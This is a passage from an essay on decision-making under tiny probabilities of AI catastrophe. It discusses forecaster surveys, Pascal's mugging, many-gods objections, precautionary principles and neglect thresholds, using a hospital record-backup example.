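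The case suggests asking whether a very small figure describes what people have found or what they hope to achieve. It doesn't show that official estimates are usually a thousand times too low, because we mostly hear about the estimates that preceded disasters.

### Asking experts and forecasters

For catastrophes caused by AI, there is no test record and no physics comparable to the collider reviews, so most published figures come from asking people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026. The institute asked AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in earlier forecasting contests. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The experts' median estimates for a catastrophe caused by AI depended heavily on how fast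 AI improves before 2030:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI can match or surpass the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even the lowest of these figures is 800 times one in a million.

Superforecasters gave much lower figures when the institute asked about catastrophes of the same size in a 2022 tournament. Their median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13%, compared with 12% for the AI experts. For a catastrophe by 2030, the medians were 0.01% and 0.35%. The experts' median was therefore about six times the superforecasters' for 2100, and 35 times for 2030, where the probabilities were smaller.

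Forecasters seem to disagree less about whether AI will do serious harm than about how severe the harm will be. In the 2026 survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance, and the median expert 62%, that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Some participants doubted that any disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, because they expected smaller ones to prompt governments to act first.

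The medians also hide a lot of variation. In the same series of surveys, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. People who rarely deal with tiny probabilities can also give very different answers depending on how the question is asked. When the 2022 researchers asked members of the public about existential risk, the median answer was 5% with one form of the question and 1 in 15 million with another.

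The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* checked the 38 of 172 questions from 2022 whose answers had become known. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. But both groups expected clean-energy technology to advance faster than it did, so they didn't underestimate technological progress across the board.

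By 2026 the superforecasters were no longer more cautious than the experts about AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, their median date for AI that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts.

This doesn't settle which group to believe about catastrophe, because people's accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. A forecast of "one in a million" is also very hard to check. By the rule of three, we would need three million such forecasts without a hit to confirm that the true rate was that low. Combining forecasts does seem to help. The group's median forecasts were considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, though they didn't beat a simple extrapolation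 of past trends.

### The case against using these numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable for governments to base policy on. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, but no past events are similar enough to the creation of advanced AI to support such an estimate. There is also no theory of how AI would wipe out humanity comparable to the physics astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's path. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that putting a number on it makes a guess look like a measurement. A good record of forecasting elections or wars doesn't show that someone can forecast an event with no precedent.

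They also object on democratic grounds. A government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and an expert's hunch is not such a reason. They prefer policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* objects instead that people who worry about AI give any imaginable disaster at least a 1% chance. The chance that 20 fair coins all land heads is below one in a million, and for 40 coins it is below one in a trillion. The essay argues that many large systems resemble the coins, in that the probability of an extreme outcome quickly approaches zero as the system grows. It adds that past industrial revolutions all eventually slowed down, and that there is no reason to expect AI to be different.

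He also rejects the reply that our own reasoning might be mistaken. He argues that a well-supported pattern should stand until someone produces contrary evidence or finds a definite flaw, and that anyone who lets doubt alone override it should also worry about Pascal's original wager.

He is right that tiny probabilities can be reasonable, and Ord and colleagues agree, noting that nobody could run a lottery otherwise. But his example depends on knowing how coins work. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone has swapped in coins with two heads, the chance of 40 heads is about 1 in 10,000, and the one-in-a-trillion figure no longer matters. People who have handled coins all their lives can reasonably put the chance of a swap very low. The builder has had his system for a year and knows less about what could go wrong inside it.

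A reader of the essay gave a better reason for a low but noticeable probability. He listed several specific ways an AI disaster might happen, such as training towards a wrong goal or a deliberately destructive design, gave each a small probability, and added these up. He wondered whether he had good reasons for them or was just reluctant to write zero. Anyone making such a list should ask the same question about every item.

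### Whether anyone can do without a number

The blogger Scott Alexander uses the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the argument that a situation is completely uncertain and therefore "it'll be fine". His Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* replies to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology as radical as AI. Cowen called existential risk from AI a distant possibility, like every other future one might imagine, and thought we should go ahead.

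Alexander compares this with the arrival of a hundred-mile-long alien starship. We would have no idea what would happen, and we would be foolish to relax. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want wouldn't bring the chance of disaster down to 1%, because we have no reason to think they are all equally likely.

Cowen's argument is a little better than the fallacy, because he also appeals to history. People couldn't foresee the effects of fire or the printing press either, and they were right to go ahead. Alexander replies that more intelligent human species repeatedly replaced their predecessors, and that choosing between such comparisons takes an argument. Even Cowen's history doesn't establish much, because if there have been a hundred major inventions and none has destroyed humanity, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on the chance that the next one will.

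Alexander's advice for total ignorance is less convincing. He says that if we know nothing about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", we should give it a probability of 50%. But then we should also give 50% to "bloxors are greeblic and heavy", and both figures can be right only if every greeblic bloxor is certain to be heavy. The probability depends on how someone phrases the question, which is the fault he finds in the list of things the aliens might want.

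He is more convincing when he says that people have to make a best guess. Price similarly argues that people have to work with rough probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options. Suppose a separate copy of the hospital's records costs $1,000 and removes nine-tenths of the risk of a $10 million loss. The copy breaks even if the chance of that loss is 1 in 9,000. If the hospital declines the copy because nobody can give it a reliable number, it makes the same choice as if it had judged the risk to be below 1 in 9,000.

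Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this, because they don't recommend doing nothing. The hospital should probably keep a copy anyway, in case of fires and ordinary software faults. Their advice works less well for a precaution that is expensive and useful only against the disputed danger. Anyone who adopts or rejects such a precaution is relying on some view of how likely the danger is, and it seems better to state that view so that others can criticise it.

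### Letting insurers price a catastrophe

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a more disciplined way to estimate these probabilities. They think the main difficulty is imagining the disasters in the first place, because nobody can estimate the probability of a disaster nobody has thought of, and people mostly think of disasters that resemble past ones. They want one team to write detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes and a separate team of insurance underwriters to estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the teams would repeat the process regularly.

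If underwriters thought a typical hospital would have a certain failure once in 2,000 years, and that it would cost $20 million, the expected loss would be $10,000 a year. The hospital could compare that with the price of a precaution.

Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the writers and underwriters independent, presumably because people who have spent weeks on a story may come to find it likely. They expect the process to reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency, since writers have to turn a vague worry into a sequence of events that someone can check step by step. But every added detail makes a story less probable, even if it makes the story easier to believe. An underwriter who correctly gives one detailed scenario a tiny probability still has to estimate how many similar scenarios nobody wrote down.

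The precedent is terrorism insurance in the United States. For 2024, the federal programme asked insurers to imagine a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. It specified the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and workers' claims.

This shows that insurers can estimate the cost of a disaster that has never happened. But the passage that Carpenter and colleagues quote is about how much the bomb would cost if it went off, not how likely it is to go off. In the break-even formula, the insurers were estimating *H*, while the colleague and the builder disagree mainly about *p*. To estimate *p*, an underwriter would have to rely on the same tests, arguments and judgement as everyone else, but could lose money if the estimate was too low. That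 incentive could make estimates more careful for a hospital's lost records, but not for human extinction, because no insurer would ever have to pay the claim.

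## The objection that the argument proves too much

The main objection to the small-risk argument is that it seems to justify precautions against any disaster someone can describe. The colleague's case for a separate copy of the records can be repeated with a curse that wipes computers in place of the insane AI. Nobody can be certain that curses never work, so the probability is above zero, and an underwriter who can't estimate the chance of an AI disaster can't estimate the chance of a curse either. The hospital would lose the same records. A charm for the server-room door costs $10 and does no obvious harm. If the colleague's premises justify the copy, they seem to justify the charm too.

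This is a respectable way to attack an argument, but it counts only against the reasoning, and the hospital may still need the copy.

Substituting a curse for an irrational AI does little to support the objection, because a probability above zero was never enough to justify the copy either. Suppose losing the records would cost $10 million and a $10 charm is certain to stop the curse. The charm then breaks even at a probability of 1 in a million, and anyone who thinks the curse is less likely than that has no reason to buy it. The $1,000 copy needs a much higher probability, 1 in 9,000, but there is some evidence for that risk because ordinary software does sometimes delete the wrong files.

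The objectors have to explain how the argument leads to absurdity even when people do the arithmetic. They make three charges. The first is that we would have to act on ridiculous threats whenever somebody claimed the harm would be large enough. The second is that we would have to do contradictory things, because for every danger a precaution prevents, we can imagine one that it causes. The third is that we could never stop spending, because there is always another possible disaster. A good reply to one charge may not answer the others.

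### How a promise can outrun disbelief

Pascal's mugging is the standard example of a ridiculous threat or promise that seems worth acting on according to the arithmetic. In Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging*, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to return ten times as much the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents. Pascal still refuses because, although there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the man would bring him 100 livres, he is much less likely to bring 20,000 and probably doesn't have that much.

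The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers extra days of happy life instead of money. Pascal puts the probability that the man has these powers at one in a quadrillion, and the probability that he has them and will also keep any promise, however extravagant, at one in 10 quadrillion. Pascal values the money in his wallet at one happy day, so a promise of 10 quadrillion days would be a fair swap. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which is worth 100 days in expectation, 99 more than the wallet. Pascal can't find a mistake in the calculation and hands over his wallet.

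He lost the argument when he gave promises of every size the same probability. With money, he had treated bigger promises as less believable. The table shows what would have happened if he had kept doing this, so that a promise ten times as large was a tenth as likely to be kept.

| Happy days promised | Expected days if his credence stays at 1 in 10 quadrillion | Expected days if his credence falls in proportion |
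|---|---|---|
| 1 quadrillion | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 quadrillion | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 quadrillion | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1 million quadrillion | 100,000 | 0.1 |

In the last column, no promise is large enough to make handing over the wallet worthwhile. But Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* explains why it is hard to justify a credence that keeps falling this fast. In it, a stranger wants five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers. 3↑3 is 3³, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of powers with 7.6 trillion threes in it, and the stranger's number has one more arrow.

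Yudkowsky was thinking about an AI that uses a formal version of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more likely. In this version, a hypothesis becomes half as probable with each extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. This is a severe penalty by everyday standards, since 20 extra bits make a hypothesis about a million times less probable. But a very short program can produce 3↑↑↑↑3. If naming that number took 100 extra bits, the probability would fall by a factor of about 10³⁰, but the number of victims would rise by incomparably more, so the expected harm would increase.

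He considered a further penalty for hypotheses that would take a lot of computing power to simulate. This penalty would stop the mugging, but it would also count against the existence of galaxies, because simulating tiny lights painted on a backdrop would take much less. He had no solution that satisfied him.

Yudkowsky later complained that Bostrom's numbers were too small to cause the problem. Bostrom's 1,000 quadrillion is 10¹⁸, and Yudkowsky was willing to put the chance that a random stranger has such powers below 1 in 10¹⁸. He thought ordinary claims about the physical universe, which has about 10⁸⁰ atoms within range of our telescopes, shouldn't cause the problem at all.

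That seems too optimistic. Suppose the curse would kill everyone on Earth. At $11.8 million per death, 8 billion deaths come to about $94 quadrillion, so a $10 charm that was sure to prevent them would break even at a probability of about 1 in 9 quadrillion. Most of us feel the real probability is lower, but few could explain why it is less than 1 in 9 quadrillion and not, say, 1 in a quadrillion. As Ord and colleagues showed with scientific risk estimates, the chance that our own reasoning is mistaken can easily exceed such a number.

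One reader of Yudkowsky's post gave a practical reason not to pay the mugger. If you let tiny probabilities determine your decisions, anyone can control you by making unfounded claims with big enough numbers in them, and more people will try once they hear that it works. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't show where the calculation goes wrong, because the loss from being robbed repeatedly is still small compared with 3↑↑↑↑3 lives.

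### Many gods and many insane AIs

A stranger's threat also has an opposite, since he might kill the people only if you pay him. The same difficulty affects Pascal's wager, where philosophers call it the many-gods objection. *AI risk is not a Pascal’s wager* points out that many religions promise eternal bliss to believers and eternal punishment to everyone else. There could even be what Yudkowsky calls a "Professor God", who lets only atheists into heaven. If we give each of these gods a probability above zero, belief and unbelief both have an infinite expected reward, and the wager gives us no reason to choose one over the other.

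We can make the same objection in the hospital case. The colleague fears an AI that will wipe the records, which would cost the hospital $10 million if there were no copy. Now imagine another insane AI that leaves hospitals without copies alone, but publishes every patient's file if it discovers a copy it can't reach. That would also do $10 million of damage. Suppose the copy costs $1,000 and would fully protect against deletion, and that each kind of insanity has a probability of 1 in 10,000.

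| | Expected loss from deletion | Expected loss from the AI that hates copies | Cost of the copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copy | $1,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Copy | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |

The two dangers cancel only because the example gives them the same probability. In that case, the hospital would be spending $1,000 for nothing. But after looking at how often software deletes files and how rarely backups have caused problems, the hospital might instead put the probability of deletion at 1 in 1,000 and that of the copy-hating AI at 1 in a million.

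| | Expected loss from deletion | Expected loss from the AI that hates copies | Cost of the copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copy | $10,000 | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Copy | $0 | $10 | $1,000 | $1,010 |

Now the copy saves almost $9,000 in expectation. If *p* is the probability of the danger that the precaution prevents and *q* is the probability of an equally bad danger that it provokes, the precaution is worth taking when:

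(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *C*

In this example, *p* has to exceed *q* by more than 1 in 10,000. The colleague can defend a gap of that size with evidence about software, without proving that *q* is zero.

He does need to be careful about what he means by "insane". If he knows only that the system might do anything, he has no reason to think it more likely to punish hospitals without copies than hospitals with them. The objection is then correct, and his argument doesn't favor either choice. But a copy helps if the system deletes the records because of a bug, a bad objective or no reason at all. That danger depends on what the system can do, and it has permission to delete files. An AI would need a very particular motive to punish hospitals for keeping copies. Nothing about the hospital or its software suggests that motive over its opposite, so the small-risk argument is much weaker for this danger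 than for accidents.

When the stakes are astronomical, even a slight difference between *p* and *q* is enough to decide the matter. If 10¹⁸ lives are at risk and *p* exceeds *q* by one in a trillion, the difference is worth a million lives. With $10 million at stake, the same difference is worth a thousandth of a cent. Yudkowsky worried about this problem because an AI that calculated the two probabilities separately would have no reason to find them equal.

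Readers of his post disagreed about whether the mugger's threat makes harm more likely than benefit. One wrote that typing the letters QWERTYUIOP might, for all we know, cause vast suffering in some world outside ours, but nobody avoids typing them, because a benefit is just as likely. Another replied that the mugger had at least said what he would do, and people keep their word more often than chance would predict. A third thought this rule doesn't apply to somebody who opens a conversation with an outrageous claim that would make him money. These points are all reasonable, but none is nearly precise enough to establish a difference of one in a trillion. With large enough stakes, the decision therefore depends on a difference that nobody can estimate.

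### Orphan's Basilisk

A commenter on LessWrong gave a short example of this kind of threat. In it, an entity called Steve hates everyone who has heard of "Orphan's Basilisk" and will torture them forever if he ever gains unlimited knowledge and power. Anyone who reads the example has now heard of it and is therefore a target. The probability that Steve will exist is absurdly low, but the punishment is infinite, so by Pascal's reasoning the reader should be terrified.

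Nobody is frightened by Orphan's Basilisk. The commenter explains this by pointing to Anti-Steve, who is just as likely to exist and will reward you forever for knowing the same thing, but whom the story leaves out. When a description mentions only one of two equally likely possibilities, that one seems to deserve more attention. The commenter thought that Roko's basilisk frightens some people because they already fear hostile AI, so the story feels like something that could happen. Someone else in the discussion had read that its chance was about 1 in 500. The commenter called this far too high and suspected that whoever produced the estimate was picturing a vindictive human enemy.

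The example suggests a useful exercise for anyone who proposes a precaution, though it doesn't prove that every threat has an equally likely opposite. They can describe the opposite threat in equal detail, then look for evidence that favours the original. There is no such evidence in Steve's case, but there is plenty for a deleted database, because administrators have lost databases by accident and don't usually recover them that way.

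### Manson and the catastrophe principle

The philosopher Neil Manson raised the many-gods problem for environmental policy in articles published in 1999 and 2002. He was criticizing one form of the precautionary principle, a family of rules based on the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry. According to Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, Manson found that every version of the principle describes a kind of damage, sets a standard for what we must know about the link between an activity and the damage, and names a remedy.

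Under what Manson called the catastrophe principle, we must apply a remedy if, for all we know, a catastrophe is possible. Manson compared this to Pascal's wager, which treats religious belief as a precaution against what might happen after death. But for all we know, the remedy could also cause a catastrophe, in which case the principle both requires and forbids it.

The principle seems to require every precaution. *Final paper for PHIL321*, a student essay on Manson's argument, explains why exempting remedies that might themselves be catastrophic doesn't fix this. If every imaginable outcome counts as possible, we can never rule out that a remedy would lead to human extinction. Every remedy would then be exempt, so the principle would never require any precaution.

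The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar charge against strong forms of the precautionary principle. He argued that such a principle forbids both regulating and not regulating, since each carries some possible risk. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* answers that this assumes that any risk triggers the principle and that the risks on each side are about equal. Most versions apply only to serious dangers, and in the historical cases it cites, the possible harms of acting and of not acting were usually unequal. The answer is fair, but it doesn't work for every version. In 2003 Martin Peterson formulated a rule that excludes any option with a non-zero probability of a sufficiently bad outcome. If every option, including doing nothing, has some tiny chance of catastrophe, this rule excludes them all.

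The repair that the encyclopedia attributes to Daniel Steel is more promising. Steel requires that a principle never recommend against its own precaution. To meet this requirement, we decide how much safety we want, then choose the least demanding standard of evidence that avoids the contradiction. In the hospital example, "somebody can imagine it" is too weak a standard because it admits the copy-hating AI. "Similar systems have done it" admits accidental deletion but excludes the copy-hating AI. Turner and Hartzell's warning still applies, because too high a standard makes the principle useless in the uncertain cases people invented it for. Requiring that similar systems have already done the damage would be too strict for a new kind of AI.

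*Future technologies, dystopic futures and the precautionary principle* (2005) extends the charge of contradiction to proposals to halt or restrict research in AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering. According to the paper, precautionary principles strong enough to support significant restrictions lead to contradictory policies, while weaker ones avoid the contradictions but seem too weak to support the restrictions. In *New technologies, common sense and the paradoxical precautionary principle*, Clarke finds three replies unsatisfactory and adds that weak versions of the principle hardly differ from cost-benefit analysis.

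People who defend the precautionary principle as a separate rule may find that embarrassing, but advocates of the small-risk argument don't need to, because their argument is already a form of cost-benefit analysis. It can support a restriction on AI when the evidence makes *p* large enough compared with *q* and the restriction's drawbacks are small enough, and it doesn't have to support one otherwise.

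### Whether the spending would ever stop

Even if precautions never contradicted each other, there might be too many of them to take. The economist John Harsanyi mocked people who plan for the worst possible outcome by pointing out that they could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married. The same complaint can be made about the small-risk argument, since each precaution may seem a small burden, but the list of things that might go wrong is endless.

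If the possible loss is limited, so is the total amount worth spending on precautions. Suppose the most the hospital could lose in a year is $10 million, and the chance that it loses anything is 1 in 100. Its expected loss from all causes together is then at most $100,000. Precautions against those losses can't together be worth more than that, even if the staff can imagine a billion ways for the loss to happen.

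The probabilities are limited too. If someone lists a billion possible causes and gives each a one-in-a-million chance of being the first to strike this year, the probabilities add up to 1,000. Only one cause can be first, so they should add up to no more than 1, and nearly all of them must be much too high. People often say "one in a million" to mean that they can't rule something out. This is harmless for a single possibility, but they can't do it for everything they can imagine without contradicting themselves.

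This reply fails if the stake is unlimited. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* notes that a precautionary principle needs a limiting clause, because otherwise the slightest increase in the risk of catastrophe could outweigh any benefit. It considers two kinds of clause and argues that each violates a condition that a good rule for choosing between risky policies should satisfy. So adding "within reason" isn't enough to fix an argument that treats catastrophe as infinitely bad. The hospital's calculation needs no such clause, because it puts a finite value on the loss.

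For dangers to the whole world, Yudkowsky suggests looking for better uses of the money. If a project has only a tiny chance of affecting humanity's future, he thinks there should be another with a larger chance of an equally large effect. Funding the better projects first would keep money from being spent on curses until those projects had enough. After that, somebody with an unlimited stake would still have a reason to pay for the charm.

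### "The probabilities aren't tiny"

Writers who worry about AI answer the comparison with Pascal in several ways, and they don't all defend the same claim. Price connects the objection with the night before *Challenger*'s last launch, when engineers warned about the cold and a NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until "next April". Price imagines the general complaint as "launch – never?", since somebody can always claim a big enough disaster. He calls this a reasonable point and says any practical answer will have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. But he thinks it hardly matters for AI, where the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". Häggström also rejects the comparison, because his own probability estimate is close to 10%.

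One reply is that the danger of AI is not improbable. If that is right, it answers anyone who dismisses the danger as a Pascal's mugging, but it gives up the small-risk argument, which was supposed to work for somebody who thinks the danger is improbable. A builder who puts the chance of deletion at 1 in 100,000 may ask why he should bother with it. Telling him that other people give a different danger a probability of 10% doesn't answer his question.

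A danger of one in a million would be over the limit Price took from aviation, yet most people would call it tiny. To defend his standard, he still needs a reason to take some tiny probabilities seriously and ignore others. His remark about expertise gives part of that reason, since an engineer who has studied the seals offers better evidence than a man in an alley. It helps less when the experts disagree as much as they do about AI.

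### Small probabilities that people already act on

Lewis does defend acting on small probabilities. Besides aviation, he mentions buildings, which collapse perhaps once in a million years of use or less often, and asteroids. He puts the chance of an asteroid large enough to wipe us out hitting the Earth at between one in a million and one in 10 million per century. Astronomers look for such asteroids anyway, and most people are glad they do.

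Voting is his most useful example, because the probability can keep shrinking without changing the expected value of a vote. Suppose an election has 10 million voters, the chance that one vote decides it is 1 in 10 million, and the better government would be worth $100 to each voter. The total benefit is $1 billion, so a vote is worth $100 to the electorate in expectation. In a country with 100 million voters, the chance is ten times smaller and the benefit ten times larger, so a vote is still worth $100. A rule against acting on any chance below one in a million would rule out voting in big countries, even though a vote is worth as much there as in small ones.

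These examples show that the small-risk argument is not absurd in itself, and that we can trust it when the probability rests on data or a model that people can check. Engineers count collapses, astronomers count asteroids, and the chance of a decisive vote follows from such a model. One of Lewis's readers proposed that this support matters more than the size of the probability. If good observations showed that a new telescope had a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving humanity, we could use that figure like any other, but an invented probability could be wrong by a factor of a billion.

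Lewis mostly agreed, but preferred to put the doubt into the estimate. If an AI danger sounded outlandish, he would lower its probability, perhaps by several factors of ten, and then take the result at face value. This has the advantage of keeping a single rule for every decision. But somebody has to decide how far to lower the number, and the answer for the curse that kills everyone depends on whether they choose one in a quadrillion or one in 10 quadrillion. Lewis didn't claim to settle such cases. He allowed that a probability of 1 in 10 billion could reasonably count as Pascalian, and that quite different rules might apply at 10⁻⁶⁰.

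### High stakes and low probabilities

Yudkowsky complains that people use the name "Pascal's mugging" for anything with high stakes, though he meant it for a problem about vanishingly small probabilities. He says it came to describe the feeling of being mugged that some people get when they hear about a charity with enormous ambitions, whether or not its chance of success is supposed to be low. He has written that this makes him regret inventing the term. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry, *Pascal’s Mugging*, also calls this use incorrect.

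A large stake doesn't by itself make an outcome unlikely, as Yudkowsky had argued about Pascal's wager, but the size of a claim can be evidence about the person making it. Bostrom's mugger raises his offer because smaller offers failed, which is a good reason to believe him less. The *Nature* editorial that Price criticises similarly suggests that talk of all-powerful AI suits technology companies because it attracts investment. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check a claim against other evidence, but it can't show that the claim is false. A colleague who wants a $1,000 copy and gains nothing from it has hardly any such motive.

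For existential risk, Yudkowsky rejects the small-risk argument about as firmly as its critics do. He disclaims all reasoning that multiplies a tiny probability by a huge impact, except for small contributions to a large effort that has a serious chance of success. This fits awkwardly with his advice to keep AI designs far away from outcomes worse than extinction, since he thinks such outcomes would take unusually bad luck. He could reply that a designer has to choose some design anyway and can choose a safer one without neglecting a more probable danger, but this works only if the safer design requires little sacrifice.

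### Dangers with a known mechanism

The remaining reply is that a possibility we have independent reason to believe in differs from one made up to win an argument. The sign flip is of the first kind. We know how it can happen, which gives us a reason to think that *p* is greater than *q*, so the opposite possibility no longer cancels it out.

A mechanism alone isn't enough to justify a precaution, because a clever person can invent one for almost anything. Steve's behavior, for example, could be explained by making him a neglected research project with a grudge. It helps to ask whether anyone would have thought of the danger if they weren't looking for an example, and whether the story contains details that serve only to make the precaution seem necessary. Steve's hatred of people who have heard of him is such a detail. Programmers worried about database commands that delete more than the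 user intended long before anyone argued about insane AI, so that danger wasn't invented to support the argument.

A lack of precedent can also mislead, because the first accident of any kind has none. People who waited for a precedent would have ignored the warnings about *Challenger*'s seals until the seals had killed somebody. The engineers could cite no earlier disaster, but what they knew about the seals was enough to justify delaying the launch. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposes that precautionary reasoning should cover only "realistic" threats, but leaves open what makes a threat realistic. Knowledge of how the parts behave seems a better test than a record of past disasters, although for modern AI systems that knowledge is limited too.

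### Which version survives

The charge about contradictory actions is the weakest of the three against a precaution like the copy, where evidence makes the danger more likely than its opposite. It is decisive against precautions supported only by the possibility that an AI we know nothing about is malicious. The charge of endless spending fails when the possible losses are limited, because the total worth spending to prevent them is limited too.

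The objection about ridiculous threats still holds when the stake can grow without limit or is already as large as everyone's life. It doesn't apply to the colleague, whose stake is fixed and whose worry has some evidence behind it. With stakes that large, the break-even probability can fall below any credence that people know how to defend, and at about the same point there is no more evidence to separate *p* from *q*. Someone can then do the whole calculation correctly and still buy the charm. To avoid that, we would have to change the rule of maximising expected value or find a reason to give even less credence to anyone who claims power over that many lives. We could change the rule, for instance, by ignoring probabilities below some threshold or by capping how much any outcome can count.

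## Rules for deciding under very small probabilities

Philosophers have proposed several rules that would let the hospital buy the copy and refuse the charm. A few philosophers defend expected value unchanged, despite its strange results, because they think the alternatives are worse.

### Neglect thresholds

A neglect threshold is a probability below which we treat a possibility as if it couldn't happen. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this approach in a 1714 letter, as Beckstead and Thomas (2023) note in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000. That was roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within the next day, and Buffon thought men of that age sensibly ignored it.

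Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, defends this kind of rule with Pascal's mugging and the St Petersburg game. In the game, a casino tosses a coin until it lands heads. It pays $2 if the first heads comes on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The 1/2 chance of $2 adds $1 to the expected payout, the 1/4 chance of $4 adds another $1, and so on without end. The expected payout is therefore infinite, and someone who maximises expected money should pay any price to play. But if she pays $1 million, she has only about a 1 in 524,000 chance of getting her money back. Monton objects that people who decide this way will needlessly, and almost certainly, end up poor. If she ignores every outcome less likely than one in a million, only the first 19 possible outcomes count, and the game is worth $19.

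Ignoring every probability below a threshold causes trouble when a risk has many parts. Suppose an AI system could cause a $10 billion disaster in a thousand distinct ways, each with a probability of one in a billion, and no two can happen together. With a threshold of 1 in 10 million, we ignore each of them. Yet the chance that one of them happens is one in a million, ten times the threshold. A safety check that cost $100 and halved this chance would prevent $5,000 of expected harm, but anyone who applied the threshold to each way separately would skip it.

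Dividing up time has the same effect. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Pascal’s Mugging* points out that an existential risk of 1 in 100 per century is also a risk of 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. With a threshold between those two numbers, we would take the risk seriously if it were stated per century and ignore it if it were stated per minute.

### Grouping the outcomes

An obvious repair is to add up the probabilities of all the ways of reaching the same result before applying the threshold, but this requires deciding which results count as the same. "The system deletes the records" might have a probability of 1 in 1,000. Every deletion has to happen in some specific way, though, and each specific way, such as at 3.14 on a Tuesday, starting with the patients whose names begin with K, is far less likely. Beckstead and Thomas raise this problem with an even chance of ten more years of happy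 life. If we distinguish finely enough between the ways those years could go, each one falls below the threshold and the offer looks worthless. Very broad groups cause the opposite problem. "Something terrible happens" includes far-fetched possibilities such as curses along with ordinary ones such as fires, so its probability is high and we can't ignore any of them.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a version called tail discounting, which doesn't depend on how we group outcomes. We rank an action's possible results from worst to best. A result is in the bad tail if the chance of a result at least that bad is below the threshold, and in the good tail if the chance of one at least that good is below it. We use the tails only to break ties. This deals with the thousand faults, because the chance of losing at least $10 billion is one in a million, however many ways that could happen.

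Tail discounting still gives strange results close to the threshold. In one of their examples, the chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is a trillionth of a percent below the threshold, so under the rule it is no better than a chance two trillionths of a percent higher of creating a single life. With harms, a builder following the rule could prefer a risk of human extinction just below the threshold to a risk of losing one file just above it.

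Grouping the results of one action also doesn't help when there are many actions. The philosopher Nicholas Smith defended neglecting small probabilities in 2014, and Yoaav Isaacs replied in 2016 that this would permit arbitrarily large risks for arbitrarily small rewards, unless we gave up some very plausible reasoning about which options are better. Suppose a button pays a tenth of a cent and has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing whoever presses it. If we ignore probabilities below 1 in 10 million, every press seems worth making, because we count the money and ignore the risk of death. But a person who planned to press it 100 million times would have a 63% chance of dying before finishing.

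Barrington noticed a similar problem for his AI systems with absolute constraints, since an act that is certain to kill someone could be divided into many acts that each carry a small risk. He suggests rounding more finely once the system has taken some risk, so that it can't treat each new act as if it were the first. This seems workable for one system that keeps a tally, but a company running thousands of copies would need them to share it.

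Risk analysts call a risk small enough to ignore "de minimis". Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that any threshold for such risks either tells us to ignore things we shouldn't or is impossible for people with ordinary knowledge and brainpower to use. Suppose a lottery will kill exactly one of 100 million people. Each person's risk is 1 in 100 million, so if we apply a threshold of 1 in 10 million to each person, we ignore a certain death. We could apply the threshold to the total instead, but then we would have to identify all the small risks and work out how they combine, and one attraction of a threshold was avoiding that work.

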